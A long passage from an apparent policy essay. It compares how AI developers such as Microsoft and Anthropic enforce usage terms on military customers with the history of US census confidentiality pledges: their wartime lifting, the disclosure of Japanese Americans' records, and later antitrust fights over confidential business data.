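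The investigation appeared on 6 August, and nine days later Microsoft announced a second review with the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, but did not open the customer's files. Microsoft's records contained information on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Such records can show that a customer is storing a lot of data, but not whose voices are in the recordings. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

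Microsoft could not see the recordings partly because it had promised customers not to look at their data. That promise protects a hospital's files as well as an army's, so the company had good reason to keep it, but it also let customers break the terms with little risk of discovery. The Israeli military's own account was of little help. After the investigation appeared, its spokesperson said that Microsoft had not worked with the military on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its own records.

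Some Microsoft employees were in a position to know more, since company engineers dealt with the unit daily. One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft denied knowing that anyone was using its services to monitor civilians. Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were still reservists there, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. They were well placed to spot a breach, but reporting it could have meant informing on people they had served with.

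On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services, and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The company continued its other work, including cybersecurity for Israel.

By then, Unit 8200 had probably moved the archive out of the Netherlands. It appears to have done so within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft had stopped only its own part in the surveillance, more than three years after its engineers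 began building the system.

A developer is further removed from how an army uses its model when the army gets access through another company's cloud. The Israeli military also had extensive access to OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. OpenAI was unlikely to know what the military was asking GPT-4 if Microsoft, which ran the cloud, could not tell what the military was storing there.

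Microsoft had still not released its findings in May 2026, when Amnesty International and four other groups wrote to ask for them, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights organisation that signed the letter. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June, is a few pages long and does not describe what the AI services did. Microsoft promised closer review of national security contracts before signing them, tighter oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for staff to report misuse. The reporting channel may be the most useful of these, since Microsoft's first review missed what insiders told journalists.

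### Enforcement and dependence

Israeli officials had already worried about depending on a foreign supplier before Microsoft acted. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. Some members of Unit 8200 disliked keeping secrets abroad, and one source said buying servers would have been much cheaper. After Microsoft withdrew a service in September 2025, these critics could cite a real case, and other armed forces could also conclude that depending on a foreign supplier is risky.

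Michael's fear of losing Claude during an operation would be reasonable if the supplier itself ran the model. The D.C. Circuit has further weakened such a supplier's position by reading "manipulate" and "deny" in FASCSA to cover limits that a company enforces openly.

A developer can try to make its power to suspend service less alarming. When Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider, it also promised to keep its models available "for as long as required", on the terms it had proposed. A contract could also require notice before any suspension, or limit the suspension to the offending programme, as Microsoft did when it disabled some subscriptions and left others running. These terms protect soldiers who rely on the model for other work, but they also help a customer that is breaking the rules. Ninety days' notice, for example, is ample time to finish a project or move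 it to another supplier.

A customer that still worries about being cut off can demand the model's weights. It can then keep using the model without the developer's permission, and the developer can do little about a breach except refuse to supply the next model. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to insist on having the weights, because people could die if service suddenly stopped. Outsiders are also least able to check how these customers use a model.

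## How was census confidentiality built, and how was it lifted in the Second World War?

The US Census Bureau could still refuse officials who wanted individual answers, unlike a developer that has handed over a model's weights. Over about thirty years, American statisticians got that ability written into law. In March 1942 Congress set the law aside at the urging of the bureau's own director.

Much of the evidence comes from the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, who searched government archives for signs of wartime disclosures. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces the idea of confidentiality to the late nineteenth century, when statisticians feared that businesses would not answer fully if their answers could reach tax collectors, regulators or competitors.

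### Secret from whom?

The census was not confidential for its first fifty years. Census takers had to post copies of their returns in two public places in each district so that people could correct mistakes, according to the Census Bureau's history, *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*. The government first promised secrecy in 1840, and only to businesses. In 1880 Congress set a fine of up to $500 for census takers who disclosed statistics of property or business, and in 1890 it extended the ban to "any information".

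But the 1890 act also let local officials buy lists of residents, with each person's name, sex, age, birthplace and race, for 25 cents per hundred names. Congress wanted to keep the answers from neighbours and newspapers, but not from other parts of government. Ruggles and Magnuson (2023) argue in *It's None of Their Damn Business* that census officials have made the same mistake ever since, answering worries about government prying with a promise that no outsider would see the answers. That promise does little to reassure someone who fears the tax office. In 230 articles on census privacy from four major newspapers, dating back to 1881, they found only five that mentioned disclosure to anyone outside government.

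### A director refuses an order

In 1903 the Census Bureau moved into the new Department of Commerce and Labor. The department also contained the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies while President Theodore Roosevelt was trying to break up monopolies. Bureau of Corporations officials wanted to see the forms that manufacturers had filled in for the census. The department's secretary ordered the census director to give them access. The director refused because his bureau had collected the forms under a pledge of secrecy. The dispute went to the cabinet, which sided with the director.

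This account comes only from the statistician Walter Willcox, who told it in 1914 and warned that his memory or his information might be wrong. If Willcox was right, the director won because the cabinet agreed with him, and a later cabinet could have decided otherwise.

The bureau wanted firmer confidentiality rules for the 1910 census. A 1909 statute allowed officials to use information from a business "only for the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". The bureau could not publish figures that identified an establishment, and only its own sworn employees could examine the individual reports.

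In a proclamation in March 1910, President William Howard Taft promised households that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army service or the enforcement of any law, and that nobody could be "harmed in any way by furnishing the information required". The statute, however, let the director decide who could have data from the population forms for "genealogical or other proper purposes".

### How the promise failed in 1917

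The United States entered the First World War in 1917 and began to conscript men. The Justice Department and local draft boards asked the Census Bureau for individuals' answers to the 1910 census, mainly to check the ages of men they suspected of evading the draft. The bureau supplied many of them. Officials in Woodrow Wilson's administration argued that Taft's proclamation lacked the force of law. Ruggles and Magnuson recount that the census director, Samuel Rogers, believed every branch of government should help to get men registered. Some requests came from the men themselves, who were unsure of their ages or wanted proof for a court case.

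A government legal opinion of June 1917 allowed the director to release names and ages because "it did not appear that any person would be harmed". Release could harm a man whom the government was prosecuting for draft evasion, so the opinion makes sense only if the lawful consequences of breaking the law do not count as harm. On that reading, Taft's promise gave no protection in the cases he had named, army service and law enforcement.

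Requests continued after the war. In 1920, while the count was still under way, the Justice Department asked for answers about citizenship from Toledo, Ohio, to use in deportation cases. A second legal opinion again left the decision to the director, who could consider whether a release would interfere with the census. In 1921 states and local institutions running literacy campaigns obtained the names and addresses of people who could not read. In a letter the next year, the census director, William Steuart, admitted that his bureau was "regularly furnishing" children's ages to the tax authorities, a practice he was clearly unhappy about. The authorities used the ages to enforce a tax on businesses that employed child labour.

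The requests were hard to refuse because many people would approve of teaching adults to read or taxing child labour. The law left the decision to one official, so a director who refused had to defend his own judgment against a colleague's good cause.

Ethelbert Stewart, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics in the same years, apparently did not have this difficulty. According to a story told by a later official at the agency, when a congressional committee threatened to subpoena figures on individual car makers, Stewart replied, "You do, and I'll burn them first."

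### The statute of 1929

In 1929, with the support of census officials, Congress gave individuals the confidentiality protection that businesses already had. Anderson and Seltzer quote the law's main terms in *Discussion*, an exchange with a senior Census Bureau official. Answers could be used only for statistical purposes, and only sworn employees could examine individual reports. Nobody could use the information "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates".

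The statute took away most of the director's discretion, but the bureau could still give individual data to state governors and courts. Anderson (2022), in *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses*, points out that for most of the country's history, census law banned publications that identified people but also set out how to release their individual answers. Congress did not remove most of the release provisions until 1976.

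The Women's Bureau, an agency in the Labor Department, soon tested the new rule. In 1930 it asked for the names, addresses, occupations and employment status of women living in Rochester, New York. The Census Bureau referred the request to the Attorney General, William Mitchell, who ruled that the law did not allow it. The ruling left the police little chance of getting names, since even an agency that posed little threat had been refused. The Census Bureau then routinely turned down law-enforcement requests, including requests to check addresses that suspects in drug and immigration cases had given as alibis.

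| Protection | Whose answers | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet decision, after 1903 | Manufacturers' | A later cabinet |
| Statute of 1909 | Businesses' | Congress |
| Taft's proclamation, 1910 | Everyone's | In practice, the census director |
| Statute of 1929 | Everyone's | Congress |

A complaint from the FBI later confirmed that the 1929 statute worked. In a memorandum of April 1940, the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, complained that the Census Bureau had repeatedly and absolutely refused to give his agents information about people under investigation. One of those cases involved a Japanese American.

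### How officials stopped the FBI's bill

Within months of the outbreak of war in Europe in September 1939, the Justice Department had drafted an amendment to the census law. It would have opened individual census reports to the FBI and to army and naval intelligence, in espionage cases and "other matters relating to the national defense". The Attorney General, the Secretary of War and the Secretary of the Navy were each in charge of one of the services that wanted the records, and the amendment would have required only that one of them believe access served the public welfare.

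William Lane Austin, the census director, led the opposition. His bureau and the Commerce Department took their objections to the Division of Statistical Standards, which coordinated federal statistics in the President's Bureau of the Budget. Stuart Rice, who ran the division, wanted statistical agencies to share more data with one another, but he opposed giving investigators access to it. Rice's superior, the budget director Harold Smith, advised President Franklin Roosevelt against the bill, and early in 1940 Roosevelt agreed not to have it introduced.

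According to Anderson and Seltzer, the bill's opponents won by arguing that it would discourage people from answering the 1940 census and that it was politically unwise in a presidential election year. An agency's warning that the public will stop answering is most persuasive just before a census, and by December 1940 the bureau had its answers and the next census was almost ten years away. The election-year argument no longer applied either, because Roosevelt had already won a third term.

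### A new director asks for access

Early in 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that his resistance was part of the reason. His successor, J.C. Capt, came from the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal jobs programme, and had handled political appointments for the 1940 census. Within days of taking office he was working to open individual census records to the defence agencies.

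The bill he promoted was milder than the FBI's. It allowed the use of individual reports for "the national defense program" under rules that the Commerce Secretary would write and the President would approve, and it set penalties for misuse. The Senate passed it in August 1941, but a suspicious House Census Committee did not approve it.

On 11 December, four days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt reminded the Commerce Secretary, Jesse Jones, that the confidentiality law still bound the bureau, and suggested that an executive order could get around it. That effort failed. Smith then refused to include the change to the law in the administration's draft of the Second War Powers bill, a large package of emergency measures. Capt got it to Congress anyway, as an amendment that Jones sent to the House Judiciary Committee on 4 February 1942. The committee, which was handling the whole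 package, quickly approved the amendment.

The purpose was public. The New York Times reported that the committee had voted to "take back the promise" of 1940, and that some agencies specifically wanted information about Japanese residents. Officials thought this information would help with "mopping up" people who had evaded removal from the coast. Roosevelt's administration had the law it wanted by 27 March.

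The 1929 statute had survived two and a half years of pressure, including three months of war. The Budget Bureau and the House Census Committee both resisted changing it, but Capt persisted and found another committee. He lobbied his secretary to help open the forms, although a census director earlier in the century had defied his own secretary to keep them closed. The law protected the records well against outside officials who came to the bureau, but it relied on the bureau's director to defend it in Washington.

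### What section 1402 allowed

Section 1402 of the *Second War Powers Act* (1942) let the Commerce Secretary give any record in his department to any government agency. The head of the agency had to request the record in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". The section applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrode the 1929 protection without repealing it. It also covered records that the department already held, including answers people had given to the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality.

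The section provided that the secretary "may" make records available, so he could lawfully have refused every request.

Roosevelt's Executive Order 9157 of 9 May 1942 added the procedure for requesting records. An agency had to describe the records it wanted, name the office that would use them, and explain how they would help the war effort. It could not then use them for another purpose or pass them on to anyone the request did not cover. A person who knowingly broke these rules faced up to two years in prison. But the order did not assign anyone to check what an agency did with the records.

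The order also contained a reporting duty, but it covered only requests for information "of a statistical character". The requesting agency had to send a copy of any such request to Rice's division, and the Commerce Secretary had to tell the division what he had done about it. An agency that wanted to know how much each chemical plant produced, so as to plan national output, therefore had to report its request. But nobody had to report an FBI request for one suspect's census form, even though requests of that kind could do a person the most harm.

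Anderson and Seltzer are unsure why the order contained this duty. Rice may have wanted to restrain Capt's enthusiasm or to give his own office a bigger role.

In any case, agencies neglected the order. On 14 August 1942 Rice wrote to three of them, complaining that they had not sent him copies. He listed 26 requests from the War Production Board, which directed the conversion of industry to war work, four from the Office of Price Administration and one from the Tariff Commission, a total of at least 31 in 96 days. In the Commerce Department's archives, Anderson and Seltzer later found only one report of the kind the order required, from 1944.

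Neither section 1402 nor the order required anyone to tell Congress, a court or the people whose records an agency had obtained.

### What did businesses' records reveal?

Anderson and Seltzer found nine episodes between August 1942 and November 1945 in which the Commerce Department released confidential business data or agreed to do so. They could not find the requests for data in the Census Bureau's archived files, so they searched the files of the department's chief clerk. Agencies had to write to the Commerce Secretary, and letters between departments went through the chief clerk.

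Five of the nine requests were for mailing lists of company names and addresses. The others were for information such as the output of particular plants. The War Production Board made the earliest request on 17 August 1942, in a letter asking for confidential industrial and economic information that it needed for the war. An official passed the letter to Capt "for appropriate action" the next day, three days before the department formally agreed.

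The Treasury's request of February 1943 shows how broadly "the conduct of the war" could be interpreted. Its staff wanted lists of department stores, hat shops, furniture shops and other retailers to mail them advertisements for war bonds. The Commerce Department replied that the Treasury Secretary had to sign the request himself, but that it was sending the lists in the meantime "to avoid delays". His letter arrived almost three weeks later.

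The only request that met resistance came in 1945, when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, asked for production figures, a large part of which a business association had collected. The Commerce Department was willing to hand over what the bureau had gathered itself, but it hesitated over the association's figures because the bureau might face "severe criticism from the Industry". The Authority withdrew the request. The firms had an association that could complain and refuse to cooperate next time, while most people who had answered the population census had no comparable organization.

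Businesses seem to have accepted most of the wartime sharing, which largely served economic planning and military purchasing. Nobody knows how much of it there was. The 31 requests on Rice's lists all predate the earliest letter in the chief clerk's files, so the nine episodes cannot include any of them, and the files lack at least 31 requests from the first three months alone. Anderson and Seltzer calculate that agencies would have made about 600 requests for business data if they had kept up that pace for five years. This is a rough guess, because Rice counted requests rather than disclosures, and demand may have peaked while the war agencies were setting themselves up. But agencies later often contacted census officials directly, which left no record with the chief clerk.

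### How the army used the census against Japanese Americans

In February 1942 Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, under which the army removed more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes on the West Coast and confined them in camps. Officials disagreed about whether this was necessary. Hoover, whose agency had wanted the census records in 1939, argued that nobody had made the security case for a mass removal.

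The Census Bureau helped the army remove people of Japanese ancestry. It sent a statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to California and gave him a duplicate set of punch cards, from which staff could quickly count people of Japanese ancestry in small areas, some as small as a city block. In a 1980 memorandum, the bureau's director, Vincent Barabba, cited a government report that had called the 1940 census the most important source of information for the removal.

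The counts contained no names, so they did not obviously break the 1929 law. But an officer who knows that eleven people of Japanese ancestry live on a certain block can find them by going door to door. Anderson and Seltzer call such figures "meso data", meaning tables for areas so small that officials can use them to find a vulnerable group. Confidentiality law protected individual records but not totals, so the bureau could have given this kind of help without Section 1402, even with the 1929 protection fully in force.

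Barabba noted in the bureau's defence that it eventually published nearly all these figures in its ordinary reports. But the punch cards gave the army the figures sooner, since the bureau didn't publish them until 1943, after the army had removed Japanese Americans from the coast.

Capt wanted to go further. In January 1942 he told the bureau's advisory committee that the law required him to keep individuals' information confidential, but that if the defence authorities were missing people, he would give them "further means of checking individuals". On 21 March, six days before the Second War Powers Act took effect, he telegraphed Dedrick to use any information available to him as the war effort required, "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". These statements show that the director would not have prevented staff from handing over names before the law allowed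 it, though they don't prove that anyone did.

### The Washington list

Documents from the following year show that the Census Bureau disclosed names. On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. He was acting for the Secret Service, a Treasury agency that was investigating threats to Roosevelt. The bureau complied within seven days, and its memos bear the initials "JC", according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data*. It also gave addresses, ages, sex, citizenship and occupations, according to El Nasser (2007), in *Confidential census info helped put AJAs in camps*.

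The request stemmed from an alleged threat made 17 months earlier. In March 1942, a man of Japanese ancestry on a train to the Manzanar camp in California had allegedly told another passenger that they should have the "guts" to kill the President. By the time of the request, he was in hospital with schizophrenia. A list of the Japanese Americans in Washington seems unlikely to have helped protect Roosevelt from him.

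Section 1402 had removed the prohibition by the time the bureau made the disclosure, and Anderson and Seltzer agree with the Census Bureau that nobody broke the law. The people on the list were relying on a promise made in 1940 when the statute changed. Anyone who depends on an "any lawful use" term also runs the risk that the law will change.

Seltzer thought the quick reply pointed to a "well-established path", which would mean that the bureau had released names before. It may have, but the speed is weak evidence, because the list was short and the department had forwarded the War Production Board's much broader request within a day. The documents do not show that anyone requested or received names of Japanese Americans elsewhere in the country. It is also unclear whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list.

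Anderson and Seltzer also found references to five later requests, none about Japanese Americans, from law-enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI. According to Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, the Census Bureau gave the FBI information about other people from the 1940 census, so Hoover got at least part of what Austin had denied him.

### The protection returns

Congress repealed section 1402 on 31 March 1947 as it dismantled wartime controls more generally. The repeal took effect at once, and the 1929 statute again governed the census. Later that year the Munitions Board, a federal agency, sought confidential information from the census of manufactures. After long consultations among five agencies, officials agreed that the bureau could release the information only if the firms consented.

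The repeal did not affect records that had already left the bureau. Executive Order 9157 had not required agencies to return or destroy them, and Anderson and Seltzer have not traced the business data into the files of the agencies that received it. Investigators could also try another statute, the Federal Reports Act of 1942, which allowed some sharing between agencies and remained in force after the war.

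### Sixty years of denial

For decades the Census Bureau maintained that it had never given out names. A 1988 bureau publication stated that the War Department, which wanted to relocate Japanese Americans, "could not obtain their names and addresses from the 1940 census". Scholars believed this too. *Coming To Our Census*, an essay on social statistics and democracy, acknowledges that its author had taught the denial to students as fact.

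The bureau began to correct the record in March 2000, when Anderson and Seltzer presented a paper on its part in the removal. The director, Kenneth Prewitt, acknowledged that senior staff had "proactively cooperated with the internment" and apologised. He added that the bureau had obscured its role for years and had even suggested in some documents that it had protected Japanese Americans' rights. He thought the evidence was unclear on whether the bureau had released individual records, and he asked people to presume it innocent until someone proved otherwise.

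As late as 2006, Hermann Habermann, the bureau's deputy director, reported in *Rejoinder* that his own research, which included army records, had "found no evidence that such a violation occurred". He invited Anderson and Seltzer to produce any concrete evidence they had. In March 2007 they presented the papers on the Washington list, nearly 64 years after the bureau had compiled it. Prewitt found the papers convincing.

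Strictly speaking, they did not refute Habermann, because a disclosure that section 1402 permitted was not a violation. In *Rejoinder*, Anderson and Seltzer (2009) call a similar statement of his "technically correct but misleading". A reader told that the bureau did not break its confidentiality law will naturally assume that it kept the answers confidential.

The discovery was possible because requests had to be made in writing, which left letters in the Commerce Department's files. The requirement did not restrain anyone during the war, when nobody outside the government could read those letters.

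Evidence had also survived in the bureau's own archives. In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, Kincannon (2009), who had recently stepped down as census director, pointed to two lists of war work from December 1942 that included disclosures of individual records on both people and businesses. He said this was reason to reject any suggestion of a cover-up, and blamed poorly organised archives. Anderson and Seltzer, who had cited one of the lists in 2000, replied that they were not alleging an organised cover-up. They thought officials who had released records against their principles tended to say as little as possible about it to limit the damage, so their successors never learned what had happened.

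## Why did a confidentiality pledge fail at the Bureau of Mines while the census law recovered?

The Federal Reports Act stayed in force after the war, and antitrust enforcers tried to use it to obtain what companies had told statistical agencies in confidence. In the 1950s they pressed two agencies especially hard. The Bureau of Mines, which collected figures on oil and minerals for the Interior Department, had given companies a printed promise of confidentiality, but the department's leaders overrode it in 1957. The Census Bureau's promise was backed by a statute. Enforcers found a way around that too, and the Supreme Court approved it, but Congress closed the gap within a year. The Bureau of Mines promise is more like an AI developer's usage restriction than the census one is, because no legislature had enacted it.

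### An exception in a law about paperwork

Congress passed the Federal Reports Act in December 1942 to stop agencies from asking businesses for the same information twice. A month earlier, an executive at a maker of electric heating equipment had written to the budget director, Harold Smith, to support the bill. He warned that many businessmen doubted official promises of confidentiality and suspected that financial reports sent to the Treasury "have a habit of finding their way to the Labor Department". Smith replied that agencies kept secrets too strictly, and that when one refused to share its figures, another had to collect them again. Anderson and Seltzer found his reply in his office's files.

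The act let the budget director order one agency to share information with another. Staff who received confidential information faced the same penalties for leaking it as the staff who had collected it. Section 4(b) allowed an agency to release information only if it met one of four conditions:

1. The agency released only totals or summaries.
2. Nobody in authority had declared the information confidential when the agency collected it.
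3. The people who supplied it consented.
4. The receiving agency had authority to collect the information itself, and the law set criminal penalties for refusing to supply it.

Statistical officials thought the last condition was for agencies like their own, so that when two of them could each require a factory to report its output, the factory would have to report it only once. But the wording did not limit the receiving agency to statistical work. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce the antitrust laws, could subpoena information from companies. They concluded that they could also get it from any agency that already had it, whatever that agency had promised. This was a broad reading even of the act itself, since section 4(b) permits agencies to release information under certain conditions but does not require them to.

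The Budget Bureau saw the problem as early as 1945, when the Justice Department asked the Bureau of Mines for individual oil companies' figures. Clem Linnenberg, a budget official, thought the request failed the test because the department could not punish a company for refusing to answer. It could only recommend that a grand jury ask a court for a subpoena, and a grand jury is part of the court, not the department. But Linnenberg found nothing in the act that let his office order the Justice Department "to stop pestering the Bureau of Mines", or order the Bureau of Mines to keep the figures secret, so he suggested persuasion instead.

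### The Bureau of Mines opens its files

Companies reported to the Bureau of Mines voluntarily. Its form asked them to tick "yes" or "no" to whether the bureau might disclose their individual data. If a company ticked "no", the Interior Department promised to keep the data in confidence, "except that they may be disclosed to defense agencies", a category that does not include the Justice Department.

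The promise came under pressure after the Suez crisis of 1956 cut oil supplies to western Europe. The US government helped the big American oil companies send crude there, and in January 1957 US petrol prices rose sharply. At a Senate hearing, Estes Kefauver asked an Interior Department official what he would do about a rise of fifty cents a gallon. The official said he had no authority to act, which Kefauver called "the most outrageous statement I have ever heard". To answer the criticism, the Interior Secretary, Fred Seaton, told Congress on 14 February that he would cooperate with the Justice Department's antitrust investigation of the oil industry.

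Five days later the Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, asked the Interior Department to open all its petroleum files to the FBI and his own staff for inspection and copying. Marling Ankeny, the director of the Bureau of Mines, objected. He warned that companies might stop reporting if they decided the promise did not apply to the Justice Department, and that other agencies' voluntary surveys could suffer too. The Interior Department supported Ankeny and refused to release the confidential files.

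Brownell tried again in August. He still wanted to see every file, but he proposed that his staff would only study them and that the two departments would discuss later which documents he could use. Ankeny objected again, but on 5 September the acting secretary, Hatfield Chilson, wrote that the department "will be guided by your opinion" and that he had told the bureau to open its files.

Anderson and Seltzer find the reversal unsurprising because Brownell was powerful. He had overseen Eisenhower's 1952 election campaign and was the President's main adviser on domestic policy. His office probably mattered too, because departments look to the Attorney General for legal advice, and here he was also the one requesting the records. When an earlier Attorney General protected the census from the Women's Bureau in 1930, his department had nothing to gain from the answer.

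The limits Brownell had offered did not last. In April 1958 the Justice Department asked for formal copies of individual companies' returns for 1956 and 1957. Ankeny proposed that it subpoena the companies instead. He pointed out that a few firms accounted for so much of national production that the statistics would be worthless if a single large one stopped reporting. In May a grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for fixing prices, and that summer Ankeny's superiors again ordered him to give Justice Department officials access. The judge acquitted the companies in February 1960, as soon as the prosecution finished presenting its case. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the dispute over the files played any part in the trial.

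### "The fewer people who know"

The Budget Bureau's statistical office followed the dispute for a year before intervening directly in August 1958. By then, Justice Department lawyers had been reading the files for months. Meetings that autumn settled nothing, and on 28 November Peyton Stapp, a staff member at the office, proposed to his superiors that they give up.

Stapp planned to object by telephone rather than in writing. A firm letter would commit the Budget Bureau to stopping the Interior Department, which it was not prepared to do, and a weaker one would look like consent. He also wanted a new general policy against giving individual statistical reports to law enforcers, worded so as not to draw attention to this case. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better," he wrote, because companies everywhere might stop answering if they learned of it. Elmer Staats, the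 deputy budget director, doubted that the Budget Bureau had the power to impose even that policy, and suggested a statement to "dissuade" enforcers.

Stapp was probably right that publicity would have harmed the statistics. But secrecy also kept the oil companies that had ticked "no", which had the best reason to fight, from learning what was happening. If they had known, one of them might have gone to court or to Congress. Other companies kept answering surveys because they trusted a kind of promise that officials knew the government had broken.

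Stapp also wrote that he knew of no earlier case in which law enforcers had obtained confidential data of this sort. He seems not to have known about the disclosures his government had made during the war, little more than a decade earlier.

### How enforcers got round the census law

Census officials were in a stronger position. In 1948 they proposed to let the tax authorities see what the Zigler Canning Company had reported only if the company consented, the same condition they had agreed to for the Munitions Board. Charles Sawyer, who had been Commerce Secretary for two months, wondered whether it was "good government practice" to refuse the head of another agency. After some hesitation, he signed the letter setting that condition.

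The law behind these refusals soon became part of Title 13, the section of the US Code that governs the Census Bureau. Because Title 13 specifically protected census records, enforcers could not use the Federal Reports Act to get them. In 1953 the FTC's chairman complained to a committee reviewing the bureau's work that his staff could see only what the general public saw. The committee thought the bureau was too rigid about sharing lists of company names for statistical purposes, but it agreed that the bureau could not hand over companies' returns.

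Edward Goldfield, a senior census official at the time, recalled in 1991 that FTC staff had brought him a list of companies they wanted to check. He refused and told them to ask their own lawyers, who confirmed that he was right. He also suggested that they copy a blank census form, put the FTC's name on it and send it to the companies themselves. They objected that a company would answer a regulator as if it were testifying against itself, whereas it had answered the census honestly because it expected no harm. They wanted to "walk into court and wave a copy of a census questionnaire". If Goldfield remembered correctly, the FTC valued the answers because companies had given them under the promise of confidentiality that it was asking him to break.

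The FTC then turned to the companies' own copies of their survey forms. The bureau sent each company a spare form marked "Keep this copy for your files", so that the company could answer queries and fill in the next survey consistently. The law prevented the bureau from handing over the original, but the FTC could demand the company's copy.

### The St. Regis ruling

In 1956 the FTC began investigating whether the St. Regis Paper Company had broken the antitrust laws by buying other firms. The company resisted for years, and its own copies of its census reports were among the things it refused to hand over. By 1960 the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the FTC could demand such copies. The Seventh Circuit held in a case involving Beatrice Foods that the FTC should not "do indirectly that which it cannot do directly", but the Second Circuit ruled against St. Regis.

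Six of the nine justices sided with the FTC in the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States*, decided on 11 December 1961. The government had been divided over the case. The Commerce Department and the Budget Bureau thought the law protected the copies, while the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division thought it did not. The Solicitor General, who argued the case for the United States, told the justices that on balance he agreed with Commerce and the Budget Bureau. The Court ruled for the government on penalties but held that the law did not protect the copies, although the Solicitor General had conceded that it did.

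Justice Tom Clark's majority opinion rested on the wording of Title 13. The law forbade officials who received a census report to use it for anything but statistics or to show it to outsiders, but it did not mention a copy in the company's own files. Clark compared the copies to tax returns, which officials must keep confidential although courts can make taxpayers produce their own copies. The FTC could in any case order a company to report the same facts again. Clark also wrote that the assurances on the census form and in a 1929 presidential proclamation could not extend the statute.

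The justices do not seem to have thought the confidentiality question very important. Clark, a former Attorney General who had also worked in the Antitrust Division, spent seven pages of an eight-page internal memorandum on the company's obstruction and the penalties for it. Chief Justice Earl Warren was undecided about the copies, but noted that any company that wanted to thwart the FTC could destroy them. St. Regis also had to pay $100 for each day it had defied the FTC, or about $57,000 by the Court's dates.

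Justice Hugo Black, joined by two colleagues, dissented and accused the government of "picayunish haggling over the scope of its promise". The census form had told companies that their reports "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation". The Census Bureau does not tax, investigate or regulate anyone, so a promise that bound only the bureau would have meant almost nothing.

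Clark read the statute more accurately, but Black better understood what officials had promised companies, which was more protection than Congress had enacted. President Taft had likewise promised households more than the law provided in 1910, and both assurances failed where they went beyond the law.

### Did companies stop cooperating?

Some companies became less cooperative after the ruling, according to the statistical agencies' evidence in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962), the record of two days of hearings that summer. The census director, Richard Scammon, testified that only about 75 per cent of large retailers were answering a new monthly survey of regional sales. Before the ruling, more than 90 per cent of very large retail companies had generally cooperated. Other companies were destroying their file copies or having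 lawyers check every answer. Ewan Clague, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported that an "ominous minority" of firms had become hesitant about his surveys, even though the ruling did not apply to those surveys.

Scammon admitted that he could not measure how much of the decline was due to the ruling. He was comparing a new survey with older ones, and companies may be slower to join a new survey for other reasons. In one typical week, his staff spoke to seven large companies about the retail survey, and all seven brought up St. Regis. That is better evidence that the ruling mattered, though companies that dislike filling in forms may have used it as an excuse.

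Over three years, the FTC had sent well over a hundred requests that let companies either answer its questions or supply their copies of their census reports. It had found no company that objected to supplying the copies. A witness for the US Chamber of Commerce replied that these companies had cooperated before the ruling, when they believed they could refuse. The FTC also suggested that the Census Bureau could tell companies not to keep copies, and could lend them their old reports when they needed them.

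Representative Morris Udall doubted that destroying copies would help a company. He asked Scammon whether the bureau would send a company a duplicate of its own report, and Scammon said it normally would, perhaps for a fee. Udall said a court could then order the company to ask for one, as courts already did with tax returns. Scammon did not dispute this, but said companies would stay out of voluntary surveys.

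### Celler's objection and the agencies' reply

Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, was the most forceful opponent of the bills. He thought law enforcement should not be "a game of blind man's buff" between departments of the same government, and that the Census Bureau should give enforcers any evidence it had that a company had broken the antitrust laws. He wanted Congress to consider opening the original reports as well as the copies.

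Celler had practical reasons for wanting enforcers to see companies' census answers. To show that a merger would harm competition, the government has to establish each company's share of the market, and published census totals often covered too broad a range of products for this. Collecting the figures again cost the public money and delayed cases. Celler did not believe that companies would lie to the census if enforcers could see their answers. He argued that most businessmen are not criminals, that the law punished false answers, and that people filed accurate tax returns although other agencies could see them. He could also have argued that the customers of a price-fixing cartel never agreed to the confidentiality promise that protects it.

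The agencies replied that the bills would protect a document but leave the facts in it available. Walter Ryan of the Budget Bureau explained that the FTC could still ask a company the same questions as the census had, and the company would have to answer. It could not be forced to hand over the answers it had prepared for the census. The two sets of answers might differ for innocent reasons. The Census Bureau asked every firm in an industry for figures on the same basis, however each firm kept its books, and it wanted them before the final accounts were ready. Many answers were therefore estimates, often by junior staff. If lawyers began to vet them, the statistics would come late or get worse, which would also hurt the FTC because it relied on census totals.

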